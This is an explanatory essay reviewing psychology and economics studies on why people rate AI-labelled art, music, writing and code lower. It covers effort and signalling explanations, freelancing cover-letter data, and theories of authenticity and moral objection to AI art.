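In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran two pilot studies and five experiments on what they call the "AI-label effect". In the first experiment, 60 Chinese students rated 80 AI-made paintings, half of them under the names of invented painters. The students rated that half higher on creativity, aesthetic value, delicacy and liking, with effects between d = 0.63 and 0.92. Earlier, 62 people had rated the paintings without labels and given the two halves almost the same scores. This check was needed because each painting kept the same label throughout the experiment, so the better ones could have ended up in the human-labelled half by chance.

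These effects look much larger than Bellaiche's, partly because researchers calculate d in several ways when the same person rates work under both labels. Dividing each study's t statistic by the square root of the number of participants puts the effects on a common scale. On that scale, the effect on liking is 0.22 in Bellaiche's first study and 0.51 in Zhang's. The students were about 21 years old and took part in a laboratory, so based on de Rooij's findings on age and setting, we would expect a smaller effect in Zhang's study than in Bellaiche's.

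The effect was smaller among students with a more favourable attitude to AI. In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues invented an AI called SuperPainter, which had supposedly cost 500 million yuan and took 30 to 40 minutes to make each picture. Students rated pictures attributed to SuperPainter between those attributed to human artists and those attributed to an ordinary AI for creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy, but did not like them significantly more than the ordinary AI's. The cost and slowness may also have made SuperPainter sound like a better system, so perceived effort may not be the only reason for its higher ratings.

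The third experiment asked 120 students to choose between paintings by a company's employees and paintings by AI. Some read that the company might buy the AI to help its artists, and others that it might do so to replace them. Both groups chose the employees' supposed work more often, and the preference was stronger when jobs were at risk. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a sense of threat. But the students believed they were helping to evaluate the AI, so some may have voted to save the artists' jobs whatever they thought of the paintings.

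In the fourth experiment, the researchers told some students to focus on emotion and others to focus on technique, but the instructions made no measurable difference. The students did report paying more attention to emotion when a painting was labeled as human-made. *Defending humankind* reports a similar pattern across four experiments with 1,708 people, who found the same work less creative and felt less awe when it had an AI label. In one of those experiments, the bias appeared only among people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*.

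The AI label may also lower ratings more when people spend longer on a picture. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated paintings with Gemini 3 Pro Image and kept only those that viewers could not identify as AI-made more often than chance. One group of students saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, then rated it on first impression. Another group looked for at least five seconds and thought about its meaning. The AI label lowered liking by 0.11 points out of 7 in the hurried group and by 0.45 in the reflective group.

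Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly when people try to work out what a picture means, and fail because they assume that nobody meant anything by it. But their groups differed in viewing time, distraction and instructions, and they told the reflective group to consider the "intended creative meaning". That instruction could easily lead viewers to mark down a picture they think has no intention behind it. In a further experiment with 127 people, a caption of about 30 words describing what a painting showed and what it might evoke reduced the gap. GPT-4 drafted the captions, which never mentioned a maker.

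### Music, writing and advertising

For music, the effect depends heavily on what the AI label is compared with. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners gave music an average liking score of 3.15 if they thought it came from soundtracks, 2.87 if they thought AI had composed it, and 2.89 if they were told nothing about its origin. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, while the soundtrack label raised the score. Without the unlabelled group, the results would have looked like clear evidence of a penalty for AI. Ratings of emotional intensity were similar in all three groups.

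The effect also depends on genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a short review, describes experiments in which naming an AI composer lowered people's liking for classical music that sounded human, but did not consistently lower it for electronic music. Perhaps listeners already expect electronic music to involve machines, so the label adds little information.

Part of the loss may be that an AI label makes listeners less likely to imagine a story. *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* reports that people imagined a story for 50% of the pieces labeled as AI-made and 57% of those labeled as human-made, regardless of who had composed them. This fits Bellaiche's finding that a painting's story is related to how much the label matters.

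In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people literary passages by Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. The readers favoured text labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. Thirteen AI models that judged the same passages favoured it by 34.3 points. Haverals suggests that the models absorbed this bias from people during training. A chatbot may therefore judge a story more harshly if the author mentions that AI wrote it.

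The closest evidence on moving pictures comes from advertising. The research firm MediaScience found that AI labels on video adverts made no significant difference to brand choice, memory, liking or perceived production quality, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. But MediaCat UK describes a set of eight studies which found that disclosing AI use reduced the share of people who clicked on an advert by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products, presumably because people who buy them care more than most about how things are made.

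Labels also sometimes make no significant difference when people judge whether something works. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* reports that labels did not significantly change how persuasive more than 1,500 people found AI-written policy messages, although the labels did change who they thought had written them. In Zhang's fifth experiment, 102 students rated possible uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in clear resin. They rated ideas attributed to "AI" and to "previous participants" about equally for novelty and usefulness, though the statistical evidence for no difference was only weak to moderate.

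Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the move from art to science. It may also be because the supposed human authors were ordinary students instead of skilled artists. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average effect is −0.27 when people compare AI with a human expert, and almost exactly zero when they compare it with a non-expert. An experiment that credited paintings to amateurs, or scientific ideas to professors, could help distinguish between the two explanations.

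### Will it fade, as resistance to photography did?

Nineteenth-century painters and critics attacked photography, which is now an established art form. De Rooij told Dolan that resistance to AI may likewise be "transitional rather than permanent", pointing to the weaker bias among younger people and in some settings.

The best evidence that the effect of an AI label has declined comes from *Descriptive Statistics*, where the average effect was −0.42 in articles from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in articles from 2020 onwards. But those articles mostly concern algorithms that give advice or make decisions, and researchers asked about different systems in different years. People may have become used to algorithms, or researchers may have moved on to uses that bother people less. The articles also stop in 2023, when image generators were still new to most people.

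The effect of an AI label on art ratings has not disappeared. The Columbia team found it in its earliest experiments and again in 2023, and Wang and colleagues reported it among students in 2026. These results can't establish a trend, because the pictures, questions and participants all changed. To test for one, researchers would need to repeat one experiment every few years with the same pictures and wording.

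The comparison with photography is weak because photography won acceptance as a separate medium, with its own standards of skill. Viewers didn't have to admire a photograph as if somebody had painted it by hand, which is closer to what label experiments test with AI pictures. People might come to enjoy AI art as a genre and still think less of a "painting" when they learn that nobody painted it. Photography is also a convenient example because it succeeded, and one success is little evidence of how often people come to accept new techniques.

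The age finding does not settle the matter either. Suppose an AI label lowers ratings by 0.2 points among 25-year-olds and 0.6 among 60-year-olds. If the difference comes from growing up with the technology, today's 25-year-olds will still show a drop of about 0.2 when they are 60, and the average drop will shrink as generations replace one another. If people grow more attached to human work as they age, the same 25-year-olds will reach 0.6 and the average drop will stay the same. A survey taken in a single year cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people, or test new groups of the same ages, over decades. The age difference may also not be general, since neither Bellaiche's first study nor *Descriptive Statistics* found one.

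## Why does AI help make a work seem less impressive?

Bellaiche and colleagues and *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* both found that people think a picture took less time to make when it has an AI label. There are two main explanations for why AI help also makes a work less impressive. One is the effort heuristic, which means that people give a work credit for the hours they think went into it. The other is the loss of a signal. A polished program used to be good evidence that its maker was skilled and careful, because polish was hard to get in any other way, but AI has made it easy to produce. When Hacker News users complain about low-effort projects, they could mean that a project took too little work to deserve admiration, or that they can no longer tell from its neat appearance whether anybody thought about it.

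### Hours as a measure of quality

Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz, Leaf Van Boven and William Altermatt named the effort heuristic in a 2004 paper. In three experiments, they kept the work the same and changed only the number of hours it was said to have taken.

In the first experiment, participants read a poem. The researchers told some of them that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and told the others 18 hours. The 18-hour group liked the poem more, rated its quality higher, and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

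The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half of the participants heard that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

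In the third experiment, participants saw either a sharp or a blurred picture of a piece of medieval armour and were told that it had taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours to make. The stated hours affected judgments more among those who saw the blurred picture, which suggests that people rely on effort when they can't judge the object directly. Similarly, someone who has seen only a screenshot of a note-taking program can't tell whether it loses notes, so they have much more reason to ask how long it took to make than someone who has used it for a month.

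The poem result has not held up well. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with people recruited online and confirmed the result for paintings but not for the poem. A revised attempt at the poem experiment gave mixed results, according to *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications. The habit may also be limited to professional work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, asked students to rate everyday drawings under high-effort and low-effort descriptions, and reported an "effort-derogation effect" instead.

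Kruger and colleagues asked about liking, quality and price, but not about how impressive the work was. This matters because how impressive a work is depends partly on how difficult it was to make. The programmer's second audience is not necessarily wrong to be less impressed when it hears that her program took an afternoon, but it would be wrong to conclude from that alone that the program must lose notes.

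### Does stated effort help AI-assisted work?

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that varied a work's label and then measured how much effort people thought had gone into it. The obvious next experiment would keep the AI's role the same and change only the hours the person spent. In *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) listed a similar idea as an open question, asking whether people would object less to AI art if they knew how much time and effort it had taken.

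In *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 618 South Koreans a short video made by a person without AI. In the video, somebody either copied out a reflective text with a fountain pen or made fast geometric patterns with their fingers to music. The researchers randomly labelled the video "AI Generated" or "Creator Made", or left it unlabelled. They then asked viewers how much they agreed with statements such as that the creator must have practised a great deal.

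The AI label lowered perceived effort, while the "Creator Made" label didn't raise it compared with no label, presumably because viewers already assumed that a person had made the video. The AI label's effect was about the same for both kinds of video and didn't depend on how far viewers thought AI had taken over their feeds.

Viewers who thought more effort had gone into a video were more willing to like it, save it or look for similar ones, with a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. But Lim and colleagues assigned the labels and did not control how much effort viewers perceived, so enjoying a video may have raised both the effort ratings and the willingness to engage.

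The SuperPainter experiment, with its slow and expensive AI, came closer, but it involved no human maker. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey of 70 students, about half agreed that perfect results with no visible process feel less meaningful. As a sign of effort, the students most often picked a video of the creative process, ahead of the time spent. They may not apply these stated values when they judge an actual picture.

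Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, show one way to separate effort from other causes, although they studied makers, not audiences. Across three experiments, 651 people rated their own creative work, and they rated AI-assisted work as lower in quality and less authentic than work they had made alone. When the researchers adjusted for how much effort people thought the work contained, the gap in quality disappeared but the gap in authenticity remained. If audiences react in the same way, lower effort could explain why they think AI-assisted work is worse, but not everything they dislike about it. Unlike makers, though, audiences have to guess how much effort went into the work.

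### When polish stops being evidence

The signalling explanation comes from the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that an action that takes effort or money can reveal a hidden quality if it takes less from people who have that quality. A programmer who understands her problem can write a clear manual for her program fairly quickly, while one who doesn't will struggle and often give up. A stranger who sees a clear manual can therefore infer that the programmer probably understood the problem, even if the stranger doesn't admire hard work or care how long she spent on it.

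Bayes' rule gives the strength of that inference. Suppose that 20% of makers have thought hard about their problem. Before AI, 80% of these careful makers produce polished work, and so do 10% of the rest. The chance that a polished work comes from a careful maker is:

P(careful | polished) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 67%

Now suppose that AI raises the two rates to 95% and 80%:

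P(careful | polished) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 = 23%

The same figures are easier to follow as counts of 1,000 makers with one work each.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polished works by the 200 careful makers | 160 | 190 |
| Polished works by the other 800 | 80 | 640 |
| All polished works | 240 | 830 |
| Share of polished works by careful makers | 67% | 23% |

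The makers in this example are no less careful than before. There are 30 more polished works by careful makers, but they are much harder to find among the 640 by other makers. A stranger can now learn almost nothing about a maker's care from a work's polish, because 23% of polished works come from careful makers, barely above the 20% the stranger would have guessed without looking at the work.

AI makes polish a weaker sign of careful thought by narrowing the gap between how often careful makers and everyone else produce polished work. If AI had instead raised the careful makers' rate to 95% and left everyone else's at 10%, polish would have implied a 70% chance of careful thought, slightly more than before. Willison ran into the same problem of a narrowing gap with his half-hour projects.

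The loss also affects people who never use AI. If our programmer spends a year on her program without AI but doesn't say how she made it, a stranger who can judge only by its polish will give her the same 23% as everybody else.

### Cover letters on a freelancing site

The best field evidence comes from Freelancer, a large online marketplace where employers post small digital jobs. Workers apply with a price and a short proposal, in effect a cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they received.

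They used an AI model to score a large sample of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one fitted the job. The model checked, for example, whether the worker had read the details of the post and avoided stock phrases. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for fit. The site's records also showed how long most workers had spent between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

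Even that small effort was informative. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to pay attention to the score, because among workers who got the job, each extra point went with a chance of finishing with a five-star rating that was 1.7 percentage points higher. Much of that link came from the time the worker had spent, which employers could not see.

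In April 2023 the site added a button that wrote a proposal automatically. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. After March 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only as much to employers as a $14.85 price cut, and it no longer predicted a five-star result. Time spent still predicted one. Doubling it was associated with a chance of success 3.5 points higher in the earlier period and 3.2 points higher in the later one. The workers' attention still mattered about as much as before, but employers could no longer detect it in the text.

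The proposals' scores varied more than before, and employers could still see which proposals fitted the job better. But they could no longer infer much about the worker from that.

Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures may overstate the damage, because the simulation assumes that the signal from proposals disappears completely and nothing replaces it.

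Employers partly replaced letters with reputation scores when judging applicants, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a study of 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site between January and September 2023. After the button arrived, the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks rose by 22%. The change hurts newcomers, who have no reputation yet. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but had only five months of data from after the launch.

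Letters written without the button lost their value too. The Bayes example predicts this for people who don't use AI, since employers could not see who had pressed the button. The evidence isn't perfect, because some of those workers may have used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 a month before the button appeared. But the drop began within a month of the button's launch and was larger among employers who had hired recently, who were best placed to notice that the letters had changed.

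### Junior programmers

People who depend on a weakened signal have a reason to look for another. The economist Shiwei Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied programmers at American public companies who work on open-source projects, where future employers can see what they contribute. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, launched in June 2022 and was more useful in some programming languages than others. Ye compared programmers who mostly used the languages where it was more useful with the rest, before and after the launch.

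The gain in coding activity went mainly to senior programmers, whose activity rose by about 9% more than juniors' did, although earlier studies had generally found that AI helps junior workers most. Junior programmers turned to more original projects. Ye argues that code had become weaker evidence of ability, which matters most to people without a track record, so juniors put their effort into work where AI was less help.

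Job changes fit this explanation. Junior programmers with more exposure to AI became 1.44 percentage points more likely to move to another company in a given quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative ones tended to get better positions, while those who had only written code tended to get worse ones. There was no such effect among senior programmers or on moves within a company, where managers already know how good their staff are.

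Ye never observed who used Copilot, and inferred the motive from the pattern of results. Juniors may instead have found original projects more enjoyable once an assistant could do the routine parts. Ye also assumes that AI gives less help with creative work. That was reasonable for the Copilot of 2022, which suggested snippets as people typed, but current tools can write a whole program from a description, so original projects may now be losing some of their value as a signal as well.

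### Telling the two explanations apart

Ordinary label experiments can't separate the effort heuristic from the loss of a signal. Someone who reads "AI made this" will assume the work took fewer hours and will also stop treating its polish as evidence of care, and either change could lower their rating.

The freelancing studies mostly concern signals. An employer who wants a website fixed uses a cover letter only to predict how well the worker will do the job. Participants in picture studies, by contrast, aren't going to hire the painter, and they can see everything they need to decide whether they like the picture, so the effort heuristic is probably more important there. Signals should matter more for software, because much of a program's quality is hidden from a first-time user.

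An experiment could test this more directly by describing effort that was plainly wasted. Everyone would see the same AI-written note-taking program. One group would hear that the programmer accepted it after an afternoon, another that she then spent three months retyping the code by hand without changing anything, and a third that she spent those months testing it and fixing the problems she found. If people rate the retyped program above the one accepted after an afternoon, they are rewarding the hours themselves, which is the effort heuristic. If only the testing raises their ratings, they are treating the hours as evidence of care.

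Researchers could also give some participants direct evidence of quality, such as a record of 500 people using the program for six months without losing a note. If people use polish only to guess at quality, it should then matter very little. This is a weaker test of the effort heuristic, because Kruger's armour experiment suggests that stated hours also matter less when people can see what they are judging. The record could also convince people that the program is good without making them any more impressed by the afternoon's work.

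### Can AI-assisted work still impress?

One objection is that effort is a poor guide to value. A bad programmer may take a year to write something a good one finishes in a week, and the program that took longer is usually not better. People recognize this when reminded. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. The idea participants had in mind affected what they inferred from the artist's effort.

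Speed can even add to an achievement. We are more impressed by a chess master who finds a winning move in ten seconds than by one who needs an hour, because we attribute the speed to the player. But when someone uses AI to make a program in an afternoon, the audience attributes the speed to the tool, so it admires the maker for neither hard work nor talent. The objection is a good reason not to judge a program's quality by the hours spent on it, but it does not make the program a greater feat.

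A better reason for optimism is that people with AI can attempt more. If anyone can make a note-taking program in an afternoon, it will impress few people, but a person who builds a working hospital records system alone might impress many. In the Bayes example, suppose that 30% of careful makers can finish such a system with AI and only 2% of the others can. Then 60 of the 200 careful makers and 16 of the 800 others finish one, so a finished system implies a 79% chance of careful thought, which makes it a stronger signal than polish ever was.

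A software system that is difficult to build even with AI can still impress people, but only until the tools improve enough for careless makers to finish one too. The audience also has to know what is still difficult, and somebody who last tried an AI coding tool two years ago will probably guess wrong. The system has to work, and its size doesn't help, since an AI can write a hundred thousand lines of code about as easily as a person can ask for them.

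Skill may also shift from making things to choosing and directing, as it does for a film director. The freelancing data offer some support for this. Most workers sent the automatic letter with little or no change, but Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get a job offer when they spent longer editing. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average offer rate for these letters. Workers may have edited more carefully when a job suited them, which would explain part of the link.

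Galdin and Silbert found that the more time workers spent on letters written with the button, the lower those letters scored for tailoring. If both findings are right, the editing may have added something useful that a tailoring score does not measure, such as a detail about the worker's own experience.

Choosing among AI outputs leaves few traces in the finished work. An illustrator may generate 500 pictures and keep only the one in which the light falls correctly, while somebody else keeps the first picture. If both end up with the same image, a viewer cannot tell which of them had better judgment.

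## What makes a work seem authentic, and does AI use take it away?

The makers studied by Carson and colleagues found their AI-assisted work less authentic, and lower effort did not explain why. Some theorists think authenticity depends on a work's physical history, while others think it depends on the mind that people think they see behind the work. The two approaches lead to different conclusions about AI.

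### Originals, copies and aura

People value an original painting more than an indistinguishable copy. Newman and Bloom tested two possible reasons in *Art and authenticity* (2012). One is that the artist carried out a unique creative act, which they call a performance, while the copyist only repeated the result. This is close to what Dutton meant by an achievement. The other is that the artist physically touched the original. Many people behave as if something of a person rubs off on the objects they handle, a belief psychologists call contagion. In five experiments, participants read about an original object and a duplicate of it. The researchers varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came about. Both performance and contact mattered.

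Contact with the artist has better support outside the laboratory than uniqueness does. *The Vanity of Small Differences* describes one study in a museum and another in a lab. Contact affected judgments of artistic value in both, but uniqueness affected them only in the lab.

Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes another experiment, in which researchers told participants that a copy was made by the artist, the artist's assistant or a forger. Participants valued the forger's copy least, and they valued the assistant's copy less than the artist's even though both carried the artist's signature and would have sold for the same amount. The psychologist Ellen Winner thinks viewers believe they are reading traces of the artist's mind, and says "we're not interested in the traces of a copier's mind".

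Touch cannot be all that makes a work seem authentic. If it were, any digital illustration would seem inauthentic, not only AI-generated pictures. Nobody expects a novelist to have handled every printed copy. The author of the note-taking program never touched it, whether she typed the code or an AI wrote it, so touch cannot explain why her two audiences would disagree about whether it is really hers.

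In 1935 the critic Walter Benjamin offered a broader version of the origin account, arguing that mechanical reproduction diminishes a work's "aura", its unique presence in one time and place, which includes its material history and its position in a tradition. A fresco in the chapel it was painted for has an aura, and a poster of the fresco doesn't. But Benjamin was writing about copies, and an AI picture usually isn't a copy of any one work. An AI picture and a digital illustration that took a month to draw are both files that anyone can duplicate, so neither has an aura in his sense. Yet the r/Art moderators who banned Ben Moran cared a great deal about whether a picture was drawn by a person or generated by AI.

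### A mind behind the work

Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity* that people find a work authentic when it offers a "revealed mind", meaning that it seems to express its creator's lived experience, emotions, intentions, values and agency. In their view, origin and contact matter mostly as clues to that mind. Across six studies, they found that people saw art as more authentic when it appeared to reveal a mind in this way.

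This would explain why some replicas feel authentic. Edvard Munch repainted *The Sick Child* several times as his grief returned, and the later versions still express that grief. The art collective MSCHF copied a Warhol drawing so that nobody could identify the original, and called each sheet *Possibly Real Copy Of "Fairies"*. Any given sheet may not be Warhol's, but the joke clearly comes from someone, even if that is MSCHF. The theory would also explain why people reject some originals as inauthentic. Some listeners consider gospel music authentic only when Black artists make it, because they doubt that other performers have lived what they are singing about.

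AI-generated art is a simple case for this theory. Most people don't think an AI has lived through anything, so its pictures can impress them technically and still seem inauthentic. Messingschlager and Appel (2023), in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, had similarly argued that people appreciate such art less because they see AI as lacking both agency (the capacity to intend and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel).

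The breadth of "revealed mind" is a weakness, though. It includes feelings, plans, values and biography, so almost any reason for calling a work authentic could count as evidence for the theory. Many people also use "authentic" to mean something close to "this work expresses what its creator lived through." The theory is more informative when it predicts something other than authenticity ratings, such as what people feel or imagine when they look at a picture.

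Several experiments have studied whether AI use makes a work seem less authentic by changing only who people think made it. *Why Art Makes Us See Stories in Everyday Life*, from the University of St Andrews, reports that people described ambiguous paintings with more emotional words, such as "sadness" or "anger", when they thought an artist had made them than when they thought a computer had. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) reports that viewers also feel less empathy when they believe a machine made the work.

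However, the difference is one of degree, because audiences still see some sensitivity, intention and emotion behind AI pictures. In the second experiment in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, 250 people judged how sensitive the artist was. Their average rating was 6.90 if they thought the artist was human and 5.53 if they thought it was an AI (d = 0.66), so they still considered the AI fairly sensitive. The emotion they felt themselves differed less, at 5.58 and 5.18, a gap small enough to be chance. *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human- and AI-made art* (Hedrih, 2023) describes another experiment in which people saw intentions and emotions behind both kinds of work but felt more strongly about the human ones. Perhaps they were thinking of the person who instructed the AI.

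### Awe and the belief that creativity is human

If AI work suffers because people see no creative mind behind it, those who are surest that machines can't be creative should mark it down most. Millet and colleagues tested this in *Defending humankind*, the four experiments in which an AI label reduced awe. According to PsyPost's account of the designs, each participant judged two works, one labelled as human-made and one as AI-made, though both actually had the same kind of maker. In the first experiment, 206 Dutch students judged AI-composed music. In the others, 298 British adults judged human paintings, another 404 judged AI paintings, and 800 more judged posters. Participants said which work filled them with more awe and, in most of the experiments, which was more creative.

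The researchers used five questions to measure anthropocentric creativity beliefs, their term for the conviction that creativity is uniquely human. In the experiment with AI paintings, only people who held this conviction strongly showed the bias. In the poster experiment, the bias was again stronger among them, and participants in general were less willing to buy the poster labelled as AI-made. The drop in perceived creativity statistically accounted for the drop in awe.

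UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) presents these results as a defensive reaction, in which people disparage AI art because it challenges what it is to be human. But someone who sincerely believes that only humans can be creative would call an AI picture less creative even without feeling threatened. The results fit both explanations, because the researchers measured the belief and did not change it. People who hold it may also differ in other ways, such as worrying more about artists' jobs. The contrast effect that the Columbia team found probably also contributed to the size of the bias, because everyone compared a "human" work directly with an "AI" one.

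### Is the objection moral instead?

In early 2025 the auction house Christie's sold a collection of AI art for more than $700,000. It described the works as showing "human agency in the age of AI". More than 6,000 artists protested that companies had trained the AI models on copyrighted pictures without the artists' consent. On this reading, people object to an injustice, and they would still object if they could see a mind behind every picture.

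Artists put consent first. In interviews for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), queer artists who refuse to use AI called its development "stealing" and "theft". One compared it to tracing, which is taboo among fan artists. They may build on a base drawing that somebody has offered to the public, but they may not copy another artist's work without permission or credit. In the survey in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 81% of artists thought the makers of AI models should have to disclose which pictures they train on, and about 61% saw the models as a threat to art workers. Even so, 46% called AI art models a positive development. The interviewed artists also did not think better consent would settle everything. One described AI art as a "product" cut off from relations between people, which is much closer to Dillion's complaint than to a copyright claim.

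The clearest attempt to separate audiences' moral and aesthetic judgments is a set of three experiments, with 100 people each, that the researcher Ionela Bara describes in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. In the first, participants rated 40 pictures that DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of them also read a short account of how such a system learns from a large collection of art and its descriptions, including artists' names. Those who read it found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when somebody stood to gain money or prestige, but no less attractive. In the second experiment, telling people that some of the works had sold or won praise did not reverse the drop in moral acceptability.

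Moral disapproval can rise while aesthetic appeal stays the same. This suggests that ethics alone does not explain why an AI label makes pictures seem less beautiful, though it could explain some of the reluctance to pay for them. Bara did not ask participants about authenticity. Her account of the training did not mention consent or pay, so participants may have inferred that the artists had received nothing, or been put off by how mechanical the process sounded.

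*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* asked opponents of AI what would change their minds. Most people in its two studies did not oppose AI, but most of those who opposed AI-generated art did so regardless of its possible risks and benefits. The same was true of opponents of AI companions and legal AI. If they were mainly worried about lost jobs, evidence that AI did more good than harm ought to have mattered to them. An objection to theft could survive that evidence, though, since few people think stealing is fine as long as it is useful. A person's attitudes to the different uses also tended to be similar, as if they came from one general stance. A theory that explains hostility to AI art purely by what people want from art doesn't easily explain this pattern, because people don't expect legal documents to express their authors' feelings.

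Money worries play some part. In Malecki and colleagues' experiment, people who appreciated the supposed AI picture more also saw AI as less of a practical threat. The students in Zhang's study favoured employees' paintings more strongly when the employees might lose their jobs.

Commercial pictures offer a better test of whether people are mainly defending jobs, because they are where AI most obviously competes with working illustrators. *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence* (Messer, 2024) found in an experiment with 160 people that using AI harmed ratings of stock images and similar work less than ratings of pictures the artist intended as art. If people were mainly defending jobs, they should mind AI at least as much in the commercial work. The result fits the idea that people care about AI where they expect self-expression, since they don't expect much self-expression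 from a stock photograph.

Researchers could test directly whether AI pictures seem inauthentic because artists didn't consent to the training. They would compare two identical pictures, one from an AI trained on scraped work and the other from an AI whose developers had asked and paid every artist. If both seemed equally inauthentic, lack of consent would not be the reason.

### What makers feel

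Unlike audiences, makers know how they made a work, so they don't have to guess whether it came from them. Carson and colleagues asked people who used AI at least twice a week to recall two creative works, one they had made alone and one with AI, in random order. Participants rated how authentic they had felt while making each work, from 1 to 7. In two of the three studies, they also rated how much of their love each work contained.

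| Study | Authenticity: alone | Authenticity: with AI | Love: alone | Love: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (201 Americans) | 6.14 | 4.95 | – | – |
| 2 (250 Britons) | 6.21 | 4.97 | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| 3 (200 Americans) | 6.15 | 5.30 | 5.81 | 4.69 |

The gap in authenticity is large, but even with AI the averages are well above the midpoint of 4. Most of these people did not feel like frauds. They reported more guilt and shame about the AI-assisted work, but the averages stayed below 2 out of 7 in the second study, which measured these feelings most carefully. In the first study, they also felt less strongly that the AI-assisted work reflected who they were (4.45 versus 5.77).

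Love was the best statistical predictor of the gap in authenticity, which totaled 1.25 points in the second study. When Carson and colleagues considered five possible explanations together, differences in love accounted for 0.51 of those points, effort for 0.16 and quality for 0.05, while uniqueness and price added almost nothing. Another 0.50 points remained unexplained.

In the third study, they tried to change how much love people felt. Half of the participants read a passage about the passion that goes into creative work and described what they had felt passionate about in the piece they made alone. The other half read about how routine such work can be and described the parts they had felt indifferent about. Neither love nor authenticity differed significantly between the groups. Love for one's own work may be hard to weaken, as Carson and colleagues suggest, but without a successful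 manipulation nobody knows whether love produces the feeling of authenticity or whether people say they love whatever feels like their own.

The bigger problem is that participants chose when to use AI. Someone might write a wedding poem for her sister alone but use a chatbot to help with a product description. Both count as writing, but she would have loved the poem more even if AI had never existed. Carson and colleagues found that the two sets of works were similar in type and that participants had seldom been paid for either, which reduces this concern a little. But in the second study, 59 of the works people made alone were crafts, hobbies or DIY, compared with 25 of those they made with AI, and people often do such projects for love.

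If AI itself reduces the maker's presence in a work, using more AI should reduce it further. Carson and colleagues found that people felt less authentic the more central the AI had been, but the correlation was only −0.13. They conclude that almost any use of AI weakens the feeling of authenticity. The weak correlation could also arise if the choice of task mattered more than what the AI did.

### Can an artist express an intention through AI?

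The American artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that museum staff and other participants carried out. He did not control exactly what each person drew or where, yet people treat the drawings as authentic LeWitts because the concept is his. A prompt is also a set of written instructions. If LeWitt can express himself through drawings made by other people, it is hard to see why an artist couldn't do so through a machine. The philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds similarly argues that we should worry less about the "mind" of the program and compare AI art with works we already praise.

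The comparison with LeWitt is a good answer to anyone who thinks the artist has to hold the brush. It works less well when the instructions leave out what matters to the viewer. LeWitt's instructions supplied the concept, which is what his viewers come for. But suppose somebody asks an image generator for "an old fisherman at dusk", and the picture moves a viewer because the fisherman looks as though he has just decided to forgive someone. The person who typed the prompt never thought about forgiveness, so the viewer is responding to something nobody intended.

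Artists can reply that this describes a careless user. Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, points out that skilled prompters go back and forth with the system, using each result to work out what they mean and ask for it more precisely. If the artist noticed the look of forgiveness, wanted it and built the rest of the picture around it, then it does express an intention, much as a photographer can mean a chance expression by choosing to print it. But Dolese adds that observers can't easily reconstruct this process from the finished picture, so they tend to see the prompter as having selected the image rather than created it.

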